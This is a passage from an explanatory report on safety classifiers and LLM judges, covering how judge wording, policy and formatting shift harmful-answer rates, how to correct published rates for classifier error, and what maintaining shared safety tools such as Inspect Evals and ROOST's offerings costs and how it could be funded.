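That study had no human labels, so it measures consistency and can't show which verdicts were correct. Consistency can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini, judging regulated-advice answers it had written itself, gave them the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, but a program that always returns the same verdict would also get that perfect score.

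### Wording, policy and layout

Small changes to a judge model's instructions can affect results as much as changing the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each one to the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful-answer rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. The rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points even among versions that differed only in surface wording.

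Most of the variation came from copyright questions, where rates varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright made up a quarter of the prompts, so it could shift the overall rate by about ten points. People also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song is a harm. Reporting copyright separately gives testers a much steadier figure for everything else.

The ranking of the models was more stable than the rates. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the most harmful under every version, but the order of models in the middle often changed. Zhang had no human labels either, so testers can't use the experiment to choose among the twelve versions.

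In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) separated changes in a safety policy's wording from changes in its meaning. The judges read the policy along with records of what AI agents had done, and three people checked that each rewritten policy still meant the same. The researchers also ran identical instructions three times to see how often a verdict changed by chance. For GPT-5.4-mini, the verdicts differed in 6.8% of pairs of identical runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

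Rewriting the policy to move its exceptions from the middle to the beginning flipped a further 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all flips were on clear cases, after rewrites that should have changed nothing. The judges did respond to real changes in meaning. When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

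The layout of answers can affect the score, and models format their answers differently. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, added blank lines, spaces and indentation to answers without changing a word. On HarmBench answers, four judges gave the expected label 50% to 62% of the time after these changes, and 72% of the time after a paraphrase. On another safety test, FORTRESS, paraphrasing caused more errors than layout changes did. Each experiment used only ten or so answers, so the results suggest a risk but don't reliably measure its size.

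A tester can run the same checks in an afternoon on a few hundred saved answers by repeating the identical run, rewording the instructions twice, and removing the formatting. The tester should choose the final wording before seeing how each version scores the models, because otherwise they could pick, even unintentionally, the wording that gives the result they expected.

### Converting an old rate into a new one

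If a group still has the old models' answers, the best way to keep results comparable is to rescore them all with the new classifier. Rescoring is impossible when only the published rate survives, and even when it is possible, it doesn't show how many answers were actually harmful. In both cases, the group needs to correct the rate.

The formula near the start of the report gives the published rate that a classifier will produce from a true rate. Turned round, it gives the true rate:

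true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from the observed rate removes the false alarms that the tool would produce if every answer were harmless. Dividing by the denominator then corrects for the harmful answers it misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

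In an invented example, a group's old tool has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and reports a rate of 12%. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%. The new tool has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. With 10,000 answers, the two compare like this:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, out of 875 | 744 | 831 |
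| Harmless answers wrongly marked, out of 9,125 | 456 | 913 |
| Published rate | 12.0% | 17.4% |
| Corrected rate | 8.75% | 8.75% |

The published rate of harmful answers rises by almost half, although the answers are identical. The new tool catches more of the harmful answers, but it adds more false alarms than correct detections because harmless answers are so common. A perfectly safe model would score 5% with the old tool and 10% with the new one.

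Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected rate overstates low true rates and understates high ones. For the old tool, the switch happens at a true rate of 25%. As models become safer, false alarms may therefore make up more of their published harmful-answer rate.

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the human labels used to calculate it. Suppose the group tested 1,000 answers, and estimated sensitivity from 100 harmful answers and specificity from 100 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14% around the corrected rate of 8.75%. Most of that width comes from the harmless answers. One more false alarm among them would lower the estimated specificity by one percentage point and the corrected rate by more than one. With 900 labelled harmless answers, the interval narrows to between 6% and 12%.

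Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the budget. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge and a higher rate, about 200 labels were enough for an interval ten points wide. A group that saves money by showing its readers only the answers the classifier marked can learn how many marks were right, but it can't measure the classifier's sensitivity, because the readers never see the harmful answers it missed.

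*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a useful example of how to report a correction, although it concerns scientific peer review. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study published those counts, applied the correction, and recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples to get an interval. It also stated its main assumption, that the error rates were the same across all pairs.

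### When the correction fails

That assumption is the one most likely to fail in a safety test, and a shared correction can then make the comparison between two models less accurate. Suppose the group measures the new tool's errors on model A and applies the correction to model B as well. Both models have a true rate of 8.75%, but the tool's specificity is 0.90 on A's answers and 0.85 on B's. The tool reports 17.4% for A and 22.0% for B, which the correction changes to 8.75% and 14.1%. The correction has widened the false gap from 4.6 points to 5.4 and made it look more trustworthy.

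Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction reversed a comparison between two models. Judges graded the models' answers to exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the judges graded one model much more accurately than the other. After the shared correction, the model that had answered more questions correctly came out behind, and the interval around the result excluded the true value.

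The remedy is to label some answers from every model and report the classifier's errors separately for each. Fiedler recommends publishing Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) for each model, along with the difference between the J values. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that can't tell harmful answers from harmless ones. If the difference in J is clearly not zero, the models should not share a correction. A difference near zero is reassuring but doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

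The correction also divides by J, so a weak classifier makes the corrected rate unstable. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.25 points at a J of 0.8 and five points at a J of 0.2. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method requires a nonzero J. Several popular guard models have a J close to zero on hard material. The next table uses Yang and colleagues' results for answers to disguised harmful requests in Chinese.

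| Guard model | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 87.6% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 85.1% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4% | 93.2% | 0.39 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 92.3% | 0.39 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 0.35 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 94.4% | 0.20 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 96.9% | 0.20 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 31.1% | −0.25 |

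PolyGuard marked harmless answers more often than harmful ones, so the correction would turn a rise in its observed rate into a fall in the estimated true rate. These results come from one difficult test, and those in all eight rows would probably be better on plain requests in English. But a group can't correct results from a harder test with a J measured on an easier one.

When J is low or differs between models, a method called PPI++ works better in Fiedler's simulations. It estimates the harmful share from human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust that estimate. If people find 9% of a random sample harmful, and the classifier marks 18% of that sample but 17.4% of all the answers as harmful, the sample was slightly worse than average. The simplest version of PPI++ therefore lowers the estimate by the same 0.6 points, to 8.4%. PPI++ needs human-labelled answers from each model,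 so it costs more than a shared correction.

No formula can make scores comparable when two classifiers define harm differently. Perspective scored rudeness, while Llama Guard detects hazards such as advice on weapons. A rude refusal to help build a bomb is toxic under Perspective's definition but safe under Llama Guard's, so a group that switches between them has started a new measurement. The correction works only if both tools' errors are measured against the same human labels, made under one definition of harm.

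### Whether general language models make dedicated classifiers unnecessary

Many testers will want to replace Perspective with a general language model and a written rubric. A general model can read a whole conversation, works in many languages, and doesn't need to be trained again for each new kind of harm. JADES and StrongReject, the two most accurate evaluators in Mu's comparison, worked this way.

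General models can also interpret new slang without retraining if they are given definitions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with prompts containing terms and events from after July 2024, close to the judges' training cutoffs. Adding a short explanation of each term raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. Keeping a list of definitions up to date is much less work than retraining a classifier.

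The same study found that judges often fail to apply the safety policy they are given. Thirteen judges, most of them general models, received altered policies, such as one that treated any mention of sexual content as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. Under two of the altered policies, more than 15% of the labels on one dataset should have changed, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the policy altogether barely changed their accuracy under the standard definition. The judges seem to have applied the idea of safety they learned in training. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but asked for class 1 or 2 instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well.

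Weng and colleagues' judges changed far more of their verdicts when the policy changed, but half of the study's main sample was cases where strict and lenient human labels differed. Judges may follow a policy on borderline cases and ignore it when it contradicts their training. A tester can easily check this by running the judge with and without the policy. If the labels hardly change, the published rate reflects the judge's built-in standard rather than the policy.

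Dedicated guard models are no better in this respect. Llama Guard was among the judges that did poorly when Alloula and colleagues gave them a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The tools with low sensitivities in the table above are also dedicated ones. Yang and colleagues did not test general models as judges, and they used four of them to help produce the reference labels, so their results can't show whether dedicated or general models are more accurate.

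The choice of general model greatly affects cost. In Dev and colleagues' tests, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average score of four judges on both HarmBench and FORTRESS, and it cost about a twentieth as much per point of accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who assumes that the most expensive judge is the best may be wasting money, although the samples were too small to establish a ranking.

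The strongest argument for keeping dedicated classifiers is stability, since their saved weights remain usable after owners retire hosted general models. Better general models may solve part of the stability problem. Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, a much more capable judge, and found that rewording the policy changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the identical run did. But the verdicts still differed in 6.3% of those repeated pairs.

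General models have therefore made dedicated classifiers less necessary for deciding hard cases, but have not replaced them as a fixed standard for comparing results. A group with a long series of tests could score every answer with a saved classifier, and use a general model with a structured rubric on the answers where the classifier is most often wrong. A general model with open weights can do both jobs if the group saves the model and its instructions.

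### How long a trained judge stays accurate

A saved classifier applies the same labels over time, but newer models give it different answers to grade. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models as judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using mathematics and general knowledge questions. The training answers came from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2. On mathematics, every judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3.

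Retraining on the newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained judges still graded the older models' answers about as well as the original judges did. This second result is more useful to a group switching tools, because it suggests that an up-to-date judge can safely rescore old answers. A judge that is never retrained is more likely to be wrong about the newest models, which are usually the ones readers care about.

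Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data. A group that replaces its prompts each year to stop developers from training on them may therefore make its judge less accurate.

Proofs get harder to check as the writer improves, but an insult from a better model may be just as easy to spot, so the 7.6-point figure shouldn't be taken as the yearly decay of a safety classifier. Subtle hazards, such as plausible but incomplete dangerous instructions, are probably more like proofs in this respect. The safest course is to label a fresh sample whenever a new generation of models is added to the test, and to recalculate sensitivity and specificity from it.

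### What to publish with the switch

Readers need enough information to tell a change in the models from a change in the tool. When a group replaces its classifier, it should publish:

- **Both tools' exact versions**, with the cutoff or the full instructions and policy. Zhang's results show that the name of the judge model alone is not enough.
- **Both tools' rates on the same saved answers**, with the number of labels that changed in each direction.
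- **Sensitivity and specificity for each tested model**, with the counts of human labels behind them and the definition of harm that the readers used.
- **The corrected rates and their intervals**, next to the uncorrected ones, so that others can apply a different correction.
- **The results of repeating the run and rewording the instructions.** Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" for this, which also records the date of the check and how the program reads the judge's replies. Its separate figures are more informative than its overall score, which depends on weights that the researchers chose.
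- **What happened to disputed and unreadable verdicts.** NeMo Guard produced 625 outputs that Yang and colleagues could not convert into a label, and Qwen3Guard's sensitivity changed by 15 points depending on how they counted "disputed".

For the invented example, the notice could read: "We changed classifiers in January 2027. On the same 10,000 answers, the old tool gives a rate of 12.0% and the new one 17.4%. We estimate the true rate at 8.75% with either tool." The notice should then give the interval and the label counts. On a chart, the group should end the old line, start a new one, and show both tools' results for the period when both ran. If the old tool closed before anyone could run the two together, the chart should have a gap.

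## Working out what upkeep costs

A group that replaces its classifier pays for human labels and repeated runs once, while the maintainer of a shared classifier pays for them with every new version, for as long as people use the tool. Anyone who wants a shared classifier maintained therefore needs a yearly cost figure, but almost nobody has published one.

### What a maintainer pays for

Most of the money goes on people. Engineers retrain the model, prepare each release and repair whatever breaks when other software changes. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that maintained a library of AI tests called Inspect Evals, reported that some tests stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software. Such a change can also alter a test's results without anyone noticing, which is worse than a crash because users report crashes. Engineers also have to fix security holes quickly,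 because everyone who installs a classifier runs its maintainer's code on their own computer. Someone also has to answer users who report wrong labels.

The next cost is human labels, which are needed to train the classifier and to check each new version. Every language needs its own set. Jigsaw trained Perspective on 38 million records in 18 languages, and an average score across all 18 could easily have hidden a decline in one. A maintainer who changes only the English training data should still recheck Hindi, because the same model handles both.

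Rechecking tests takes a lot of work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the process for Inspect Evals. The team ran leading models on part of each new test and investigated if the result differed from the original by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because many test authors had not published settings such as how random the model's output was. Someone also had to repeat the manual checks whenever a test's code changed. Contributors who could not afford a full run used a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10% to 20% of the data, which the paper acknowledges could miss rare but important cases.

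The last item is computing, most of which the users pay for themselves if the tool has open weights.

### The nearest published costings

None of the owners of the twelve tools in the earlier table appears to publish what its classifier costs to maintain. Hartmann and colleagues, who want a successor to Perspective, write that the cost of one depends on its scope, languages and host institution, and that they can't credibly estimate that cost from outside. They add that research grants end long before the need for upkeep does, and that a one-off project can't pay for a tool that needs new checks as language changes.

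*Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), by Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, estimates costs for a simpler kind of tool, which compares uploaded images with a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A company would pay £17,000 to £339,000 to build the system and £4,000 to £85,000 a year to maintain it. The maintenance figure is 25% of the building cost, which is what Ofcom assumes when it has no more specific data. Meta and some other companies replied that Ofcom had underestimated maintenance or labour costs.

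A classifier would probably cost much more to maintain than the fingerprints. The fingerprints work the same way in every language, and the company using them gets the list from somebody else, so it doesn't need readers to label new material.

Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote for the regulator, estimates the cost of one of the more expensive schemes. It would check other companies' tools for detecting child abuse and terrorist material, including AI classifiers. With independent testing, the scheme would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million in its first year and £340,000 to £1.1 million a year after that. Obtaining and preparing the test data would cost £592,000 to £2.2 million, depending largely on whether the organisations that hold it share it for free. The application website and a secure testing environment would cost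 another £1 million to £4.5 million, and each round of tests would cost £91,000 to £520,000.

A scheme that only audited developers' documents would be far cheaper, at £233,000 to £1.8 million in the first year. In May 2026 Ofcom chose the audits and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The maintainer of a child abuse detector would face many of the same expenses as an independent tester, since both need secure computers and a lawful source of test images. For a classifier of ordinary text in several languages, the best guide to cost is what a similar team has spent.

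### Inspect Evals' accounts

Inspect Evals comes closest to having public accounts. It is a collection of ready-made tests and their scorers that run on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework. Jay Bailey, the collection's technical lead, says a different team runs the framework. Arcadia Impact maintained the collection under contract to the institute from January 2025, and by September had delivered work worth about £110,000. It had also paid some contractors out of its own budget, so the contract didn't cover the full cost.

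In September 2025 Arcadia Impact appealed for money on Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects. It had 1.5 full-time staff and had asked the institute to pay for 3. The institute's budget was tight, and 20% value added tax (VAT) now had to come out of the contract's value. Arcadia expected £53,000 for September to November, enough for 1.2 staff.

Arcadia had promised to give code contributors a first response and deal with bug reports within three days. It estimated from past records that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week. It was on course to have fewer than 45. The estimate left out urgent requests, which sometimes needed an answer within a day, and any growth in demand.

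Users were already spending their own time making up for the shortage. Staff at the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, told Arcadia that they did not fully trust the tests and ran their own checks before using them. Several organisations were therefore repeating work that one maintainer could have done for all of them.

Arcadia asked for and received $50,000 (about £37,000) to bring the quarter's budget to £90,000. The money was enough for roughly five weeks at the full budget. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the final $20,000, both from money that Manifund lets selected people allocate. Hobbhahn wrote that a large funder should provide "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars", and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should eventually take over.

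Three staff at a total of £90,000 a quarter cost £360,000 a year, or £120,000 each. Ofcom's *Volume 5 Annexes* (2025) gives a figure close to this, £120,609, as its higher estimate of the yearly cost of employing a software engineer. Its lower estimate, based on median British pay, is £60,305. Both estimates add 22% to wages for costs such as employers' National Insurance.

The £120,000 figure is rough. Bailey planned to start only in mid-October, so a full quarter with the same team might have cost more. A smaller team can also cost more per person because it still needs a manager. The institute's £53,000 for 1.2 staff is about £177,000 per person per year. Several of the engineers worked part-time from Australia, and a maintainer that hired full-time specialists in London might have to pay them more.

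Inspect Evals has different upkeep costs from a classifier. It had more than 90 tests by different authors, each with its own bugs, whereas a classifier is one program. The Inspect Evals maintainers didn't need to collect new slurs or hire readers in eight languages, and users ran the tests on their own computers. The accounts are therefore good evidence about the costs of staff and support, but they don't cover labelling or hosting.

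### A budget for a classifier in eight languages

Suppose a non-profit maintains a text classifier in eight languages, releases two new versions a year, publishes the weights, and runs a small hosted endpoint for researchers. The table uses Arcadia's figure of £120,000 for each full-time post. Readers earn £30 an hour and language specialists £350 a day. Both rates are near the middle of Ofcom's ranges for content moderators and professional staff.

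| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and releases | One full-time engineer | £120,000 |
| Security fixes and software updates | Half a post | £60,000 |
| Answering users | Half a post | £60,000 |
| Managing readers, contracts and accounts | Half a post | £60,000 |
| New training labels | 4,000 texts per language, three readers each, two minutes per reading | £96,000 |
| New test labels | 1,000 texts per language, read in the same way | £24,000 |
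| Rechecking each language | Five days of a specialist's time per language for each release | £28,000 |
| Computing | Two rented graphics processors all year at £2 an hour each, plus £5,000 for training | £40,000 |
| Overheads | 10% of the above | £48,800 |
| **Total** | | **£536,800** |

The team size, number of labels and processor prices are guesses, and a real maintainer should replace them. The same plan costs £318,000 at Ofcom's lowest pay rates and £588,000 at its highest. The budget assumes that the classifier already exists, and building one would cost extra.

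One thousand test texts per language is a modest number. If 200 of them are harmful and the classifier catches 160, its sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Halving that margin would require four times as many labels, which would add about £79,000 with overheads.

Each language costs about £20,000 a year, including overheads. Covering Perspective's 18 languages would raise the total to about £740,000 if the same staff could handle the extra work, while an English-only version would still cost £394,000. Most of the cost doesn't depend on how many languages the tool covers or how many people use it, so one shared classifier is much cheaper than several separate ones.

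Running the endpoint costs only about £38,500 of the total. Keeping a frozen classifier available to a modest number of researchers would therefore cost little beyond the wages of someone to keep the servers working. Google could have stopped improving Perspective and kept a small research service open. Serving 500 million requests a day would cost far more, but researchers never needed that many.

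AI agents may reduce the engineering costs. The maintainers of Inspect Evals already use checks that an agent can run. If agents halved the engineers' work in the table, the total would drop by £99,000, to about £438,000. Agents can't save much on the test labels, because those labels are there to compare the classifier with people. A maintainer who let a judge model write them would save £24,000 but could no longer spot mistakes that the judge and the classifier share.

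The amount a maintainer needs can also depend on the form of funding. If it has to pay 20% VAT out of a contract, as Arcadia did, it needs a contract worth about £644,000 to spend £536,800. The funder and maintainer should agree whether a quoted sum includes tax before anyone hires staff.

The total is about $725,000 at the exchange rate implied by Arcadia's appeal. The $150,000 a year in the earlier example of forty groups is slightly too little to pay for one of Arcadia's posts. If each group still gained $10,000, a classifier with the budget above would need 73 groups to be worth maintaining, and those groups would still have to be persuaded to pay.

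### What Inspect Evals did next

The money from the appeal covered the period to the end of November 2025. Bailey later said that Arcadia was restructuring and that he did not know how it would turn out. By November 2026, the software's download page, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), listed a new maintainer for the collection, Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. It is unclear whether the shortage of money caused the change of maintainer. The page still lists the institute as the author, so a tester who recorded only the author would send questions to the wrong organisation.

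The maintainers also cut back the work they did for other people. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* says that by the time the collection held more than 120 tests, keeping them all compatible and in good order in one package was "not sustainable". Two tests might need different versions of the same library, so setting the version for one could break the other. Carefully checking every new test made the collection more reliable but discouraged people from contributing.

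Inspect Evals has not accepted new test code since 8 May 2026. Authors now keep new tests in their own repositories and submit a short file giving each test's location. The existing tests stay in the package. The maintainers still run some checks on the listed tests, but most of the results are only for users' information and don't keep a test off the list.

Under this arrangement, adding one test can't break another, and the central team has less to review. But each author now has to maintain their own test, and users have to judge whether the author is still doing so. A list of 200 tests could come to depend on 200 maintainers, many of them researchers who will move on to other projects.

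The upkeep of a classifier would be harder to divide up. One model handles every language, so a fix for Spanish can make it worse at Portuguese, and somebody has to be responsible for the whole model. Groups in different countries could still maintain the labelled test sets for their own languages, which would spread part of the cost.

Generality Labs now accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload the test-run records that show it. Even in an open project, outside help creates work for the people who receive it. Arcadia Impact had found that its workload rose as contributors joined, mostly because it had to review what they sent. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week groups of five to ten engineers, each with a manager, and needed a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to coordinate them.

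### Seven months on a two-month grant

Some upkeep never appears in a budget because the person doing it works unpaid. Anthony Duong, a software engineer, planned to work on Inspect and Inspect Evals for two months and received two payments of $10,000, both from Hobbhahn. Duong worked for seven months, the last five without pay, and asked for another $10,000 to continue while he looked for longer-term funding.

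Duong estimated that he would have earned about $15,000 a month in industry, or $105,000 over the seven months. The two grants covered 19% of that. The projects accepted 56 of his contributions, including 28 to the framework and 25 to the test collection. Meridian Labs, which also builds tools for Inspect, based two of its packages on his work.

The project spent $20,000 on this work. A funder who budgeted the same amount for the following year would need to find another engineer willing to give up most of a salary. When costing a tool that depends on volunteers, it is safer to count their hours at a normal wage, even if nobody intends to pay it yet. The difference between that total and actual spending shows how much more money the project would need if the volunteers left.

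### Why repairs earn little credit

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that researchers attract users to their safety tests by maintaining them. It covered 31 sets of tests, published between November 2022 and November 2024, for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination (invented facts).

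Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours per attempt, and the study kept the better result. Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran as published. Another nine ran after repairs, three did not run at all, and seven offered no code. The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and references to missing folders. Only five benchmarks had flawless installation guides.

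These faults can affect results as well as waste time. If two groups repair the same benchmark differently, they may get different harmful-answer rates from the same model, and neither is likely to describe the repair in its paper.

Chu and colleagues then used citations per day as a rough measure of how widely other researchers adopted each benchmark. Citations rose with the prominence of the best-known author, measured by h-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Benchmarks with code that ran as published also had more citations than those with no code. For code that needed repairs, the advantage was not statistically clear.

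Neither code quality nor how often the authors updated the code was significantly linked to citations. One likely reason is that researchers choosing a benchmark can see immediately who wrote it and find out within a day whether it runs, but would have to read thousands of lines of code to judge its quality. Prominent authors also did not write measurably better code.

These are only correlations, from 31 benchmarks. Well-known researchers may have better ideas, and people can cite a benchmark without running it. The main quality score also measures whether code follows good programming habits, and a tidy program can still use the wrong cutoff. The study therefore doesn't show that testers would ignore a benchmark's wrong results if they knew about them.

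Still, it suggests that a researcher with a spare month would probably do more for their career by building a new benchmark than by repairing an old one. Getting the code to run before publication probably brings readers, but another month of repairs after that is unlikely to bring many more. Papers can also keep citing the old benchmark long after a software update has broken it.

Repairing a classifier mostly benefits people other than its maintainer. Suppose an update breaks a classifier and fifty groups each spend two hours getting it to work again. At Ofcom's lower rate for engineers, £31 an hour, that time costs them £3,100 in total. The maintainer could have fixed it for everyone in a day, at a cost of £265, but would have received none of the £3,100 saved.

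Some people do the work anyway. The benchmark authors updated their code more often than other authors writing on the same subjects, and may have answered questions faster. Pride in the work or a sense of duty may explain this, but employing an engineer for years still requires funding.

Response targets like Arcadia's are a better basis for a maintenance contract than citations, because a funder can check whether someone answered a bug report within three days. Choosing tools by citations would reward fame and a successful launch. For a classifier, the contract should also require newly measured error rates in every language with each release, since a maintainer could answer every message on time while the labels went out of date.

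## Pooling money in a consortium or non-profit

Few users of a shared classifier gain enough from it to pay for its maintenance on their own, but a consortium or non-profit can collect a smaller sum from each of them and hire a maintainer.

### How a pool answers free riding

In the earlier example, 40 groups each gained $10,000 a year from a classifier that cost $150,000. A consortium could ask each group to promise $3,750 a year and collect the money only if the promises covered the full cost. No group would risk paying into a fund too small to hire anyone. But a group that expected the others to make up the difference would still do better by staying out. If the consortium collected only when all 40 groups promised, no group could rely on the others to cover its share, but a single refusal would stop the plan.

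Because anyone can use the classifier without paying, consortia often sell members something extra. If a vote on which languages to add and quick answers to bug reports are together worth $4,000 a year to a group, joining for $3,750 is worthwhile. The consortium could raise money faster by letting only members use the classifier, but outsiders could then no longer rerun the members' published tests.

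Pledges also need to last several years. Arcadia Impact's appeal for Inspect Evals raised enough for about five weeks, which is barely long enough to recruit an engineer. If each of the 40 groups pledged $11,250 over three years, the maintainer could offer someone a stable job.

Members should agree on how to make decisions before anyone contributes money. If votes are proportional to contributions, the largest companies choose what counts as harmful. If every member has one vote, small members can outvote the company that pays most of the bill, and that company may leave.

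A funder's departure does more damage the larger its share of the budget. If the funder paid a share *s* of the yearly budget, and the consortium holds a reserve worth *r* years of spending, the work can continue unchanged for *r*/*s* years. A reserve worth half a year of spending lasts two and a half years if the funder paid 20%, but seven and a half months if it paid 80%.

Charging members roughly equal fees is one way to keep each member's share of the funding small. AAIF, the Linux Foundation's body for software that supports AI agents, admits at most eight members to its top tier, at $350,000 or $370,000 each. When all eight places are filled, no company supplies more than about 13% of that tier's fees. Equal fees don't guarantee small shares, though, since two members alone would each supply about half. To guarantee a limit, a consortium has to set a maximum percentage in its rules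 and turn down money above it.

### Three bodies that look after safety tools

ROOST, a non-profit for open safety tools, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, each pool money from many sources. It is unclear how Meridian Labs, a non-profit that took over a testing tool from Anthropic, is funded.

| | ROOST | MLCommons | Meridian Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Four technology companies and five philanthropic funders at launch | Members, through dues, and project sponsors | Not established |
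| What it maintains | Moderation software; it also distributes partners' models | AILuminate, a safety benchmark with its own classifier, and tests of computing speed | Petri, alongside other testing tools |
| Who governs | Its own board, with a technical advisory committee | A board drawn from universities and from small and large companies | Not established |
| What is open | The software, and many of the models | The test software and some prompts, but not the main classifier | Petri's code, but not necessarily the models it runs on |

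### ROOST's money and what it has bought

ROOST's founders had seen companies lose access to a shared tool that had one owner. Smyte was a start-up that scanned other companies' sites for abuse and spam. Twitter bought it in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025). One of those customers, the chat service Discord, had to build its own replacement and later became a founding partner of ROOST.

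ROOST launched on 10 February 2025 with more than $27 million from OpenAI, Roblox, Discord and Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). François, in *Launching ROOST*, gives the figure as $28 million and also thanks five philanthropic founding partners: AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Project Liberty Institute and Eric Schmidt's organisations. Neither source gives each funder's share, so outsiders can't tell how much funding ROOST would lose if one of them left.

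It isn't clear how long the money will last. About three months after the launch, ROOST gave the total as $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions". In-kind contributions, such as software or engineers' time, can't pay wages, and ROOST did not say how much of the total they made up. If $27 million were cash, it would last until the middle of 2030 at $5 million a year, or until early 2028 at $9 million a year, but both spending figures are guesses. A tester can get a better estimate from Form 990, the public tax return that most American non-profits file, by dividing an organisation's reserves by its yearly spending.

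Pooled money has mainly paid for software that platforms use to moderate their users. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists two programs that have reached version 1.0. Osprey applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens, and Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Coop is a console where human moderators review posts. Neither program by itself classifies chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, so both are of limited use for testing a model.

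ROOST's Model Community is more relevant to testers. It distributes safety models made by partners and gives developers a place to share policies and ask questions. Building such models is not ROOST's main work, although Platformer reported at the launch that classifiers for various kinds of harm were one of its three planned categories. The Model Community distributes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, but OpenAI still owns the model and decides whether to train another version. If OpenAI lost interest, ROOST could keep the copies available and answer questions, but retraining the model would need money and staff that ROOST has not publicly set aside for it.

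In its review of the year, ROOST (2025) offered to help owners license, package and maintain safety tools they release. It said some of the most urgently needed tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. ROOST has since helped OpenAI connect its child-abuse image classifier to Coop and announced its own study of such detectors.

ROOST's partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, may lead to new classifiers. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) describes the agreement, which the two signed at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. Mila is developing filters that detect when a chatbot encourages a young person to self-harm and direct the user towards help. Few open tools do this, and general content filters often miss the signs of a harmful conversation. ROOST will help refine and evaluate the filters and will distribute them. The announcement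 does not give a budget or specify who will retrain the filters when teenagers' language changes.

ROOST can't stop free riding, because anyone may use its software. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among its partners at launch, though Meta contributes to shared safety tools by giving away Llama Guard. ROOST relies partly on companies that need the software themselves. Discord's lawyer Clint Smith told Platformer that several companies had each built the same tools separately. Sharing the cost of one common set may therefore be cheaper for Discord, even if others pay nothing.

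### How MLCommons pays for AILuminate

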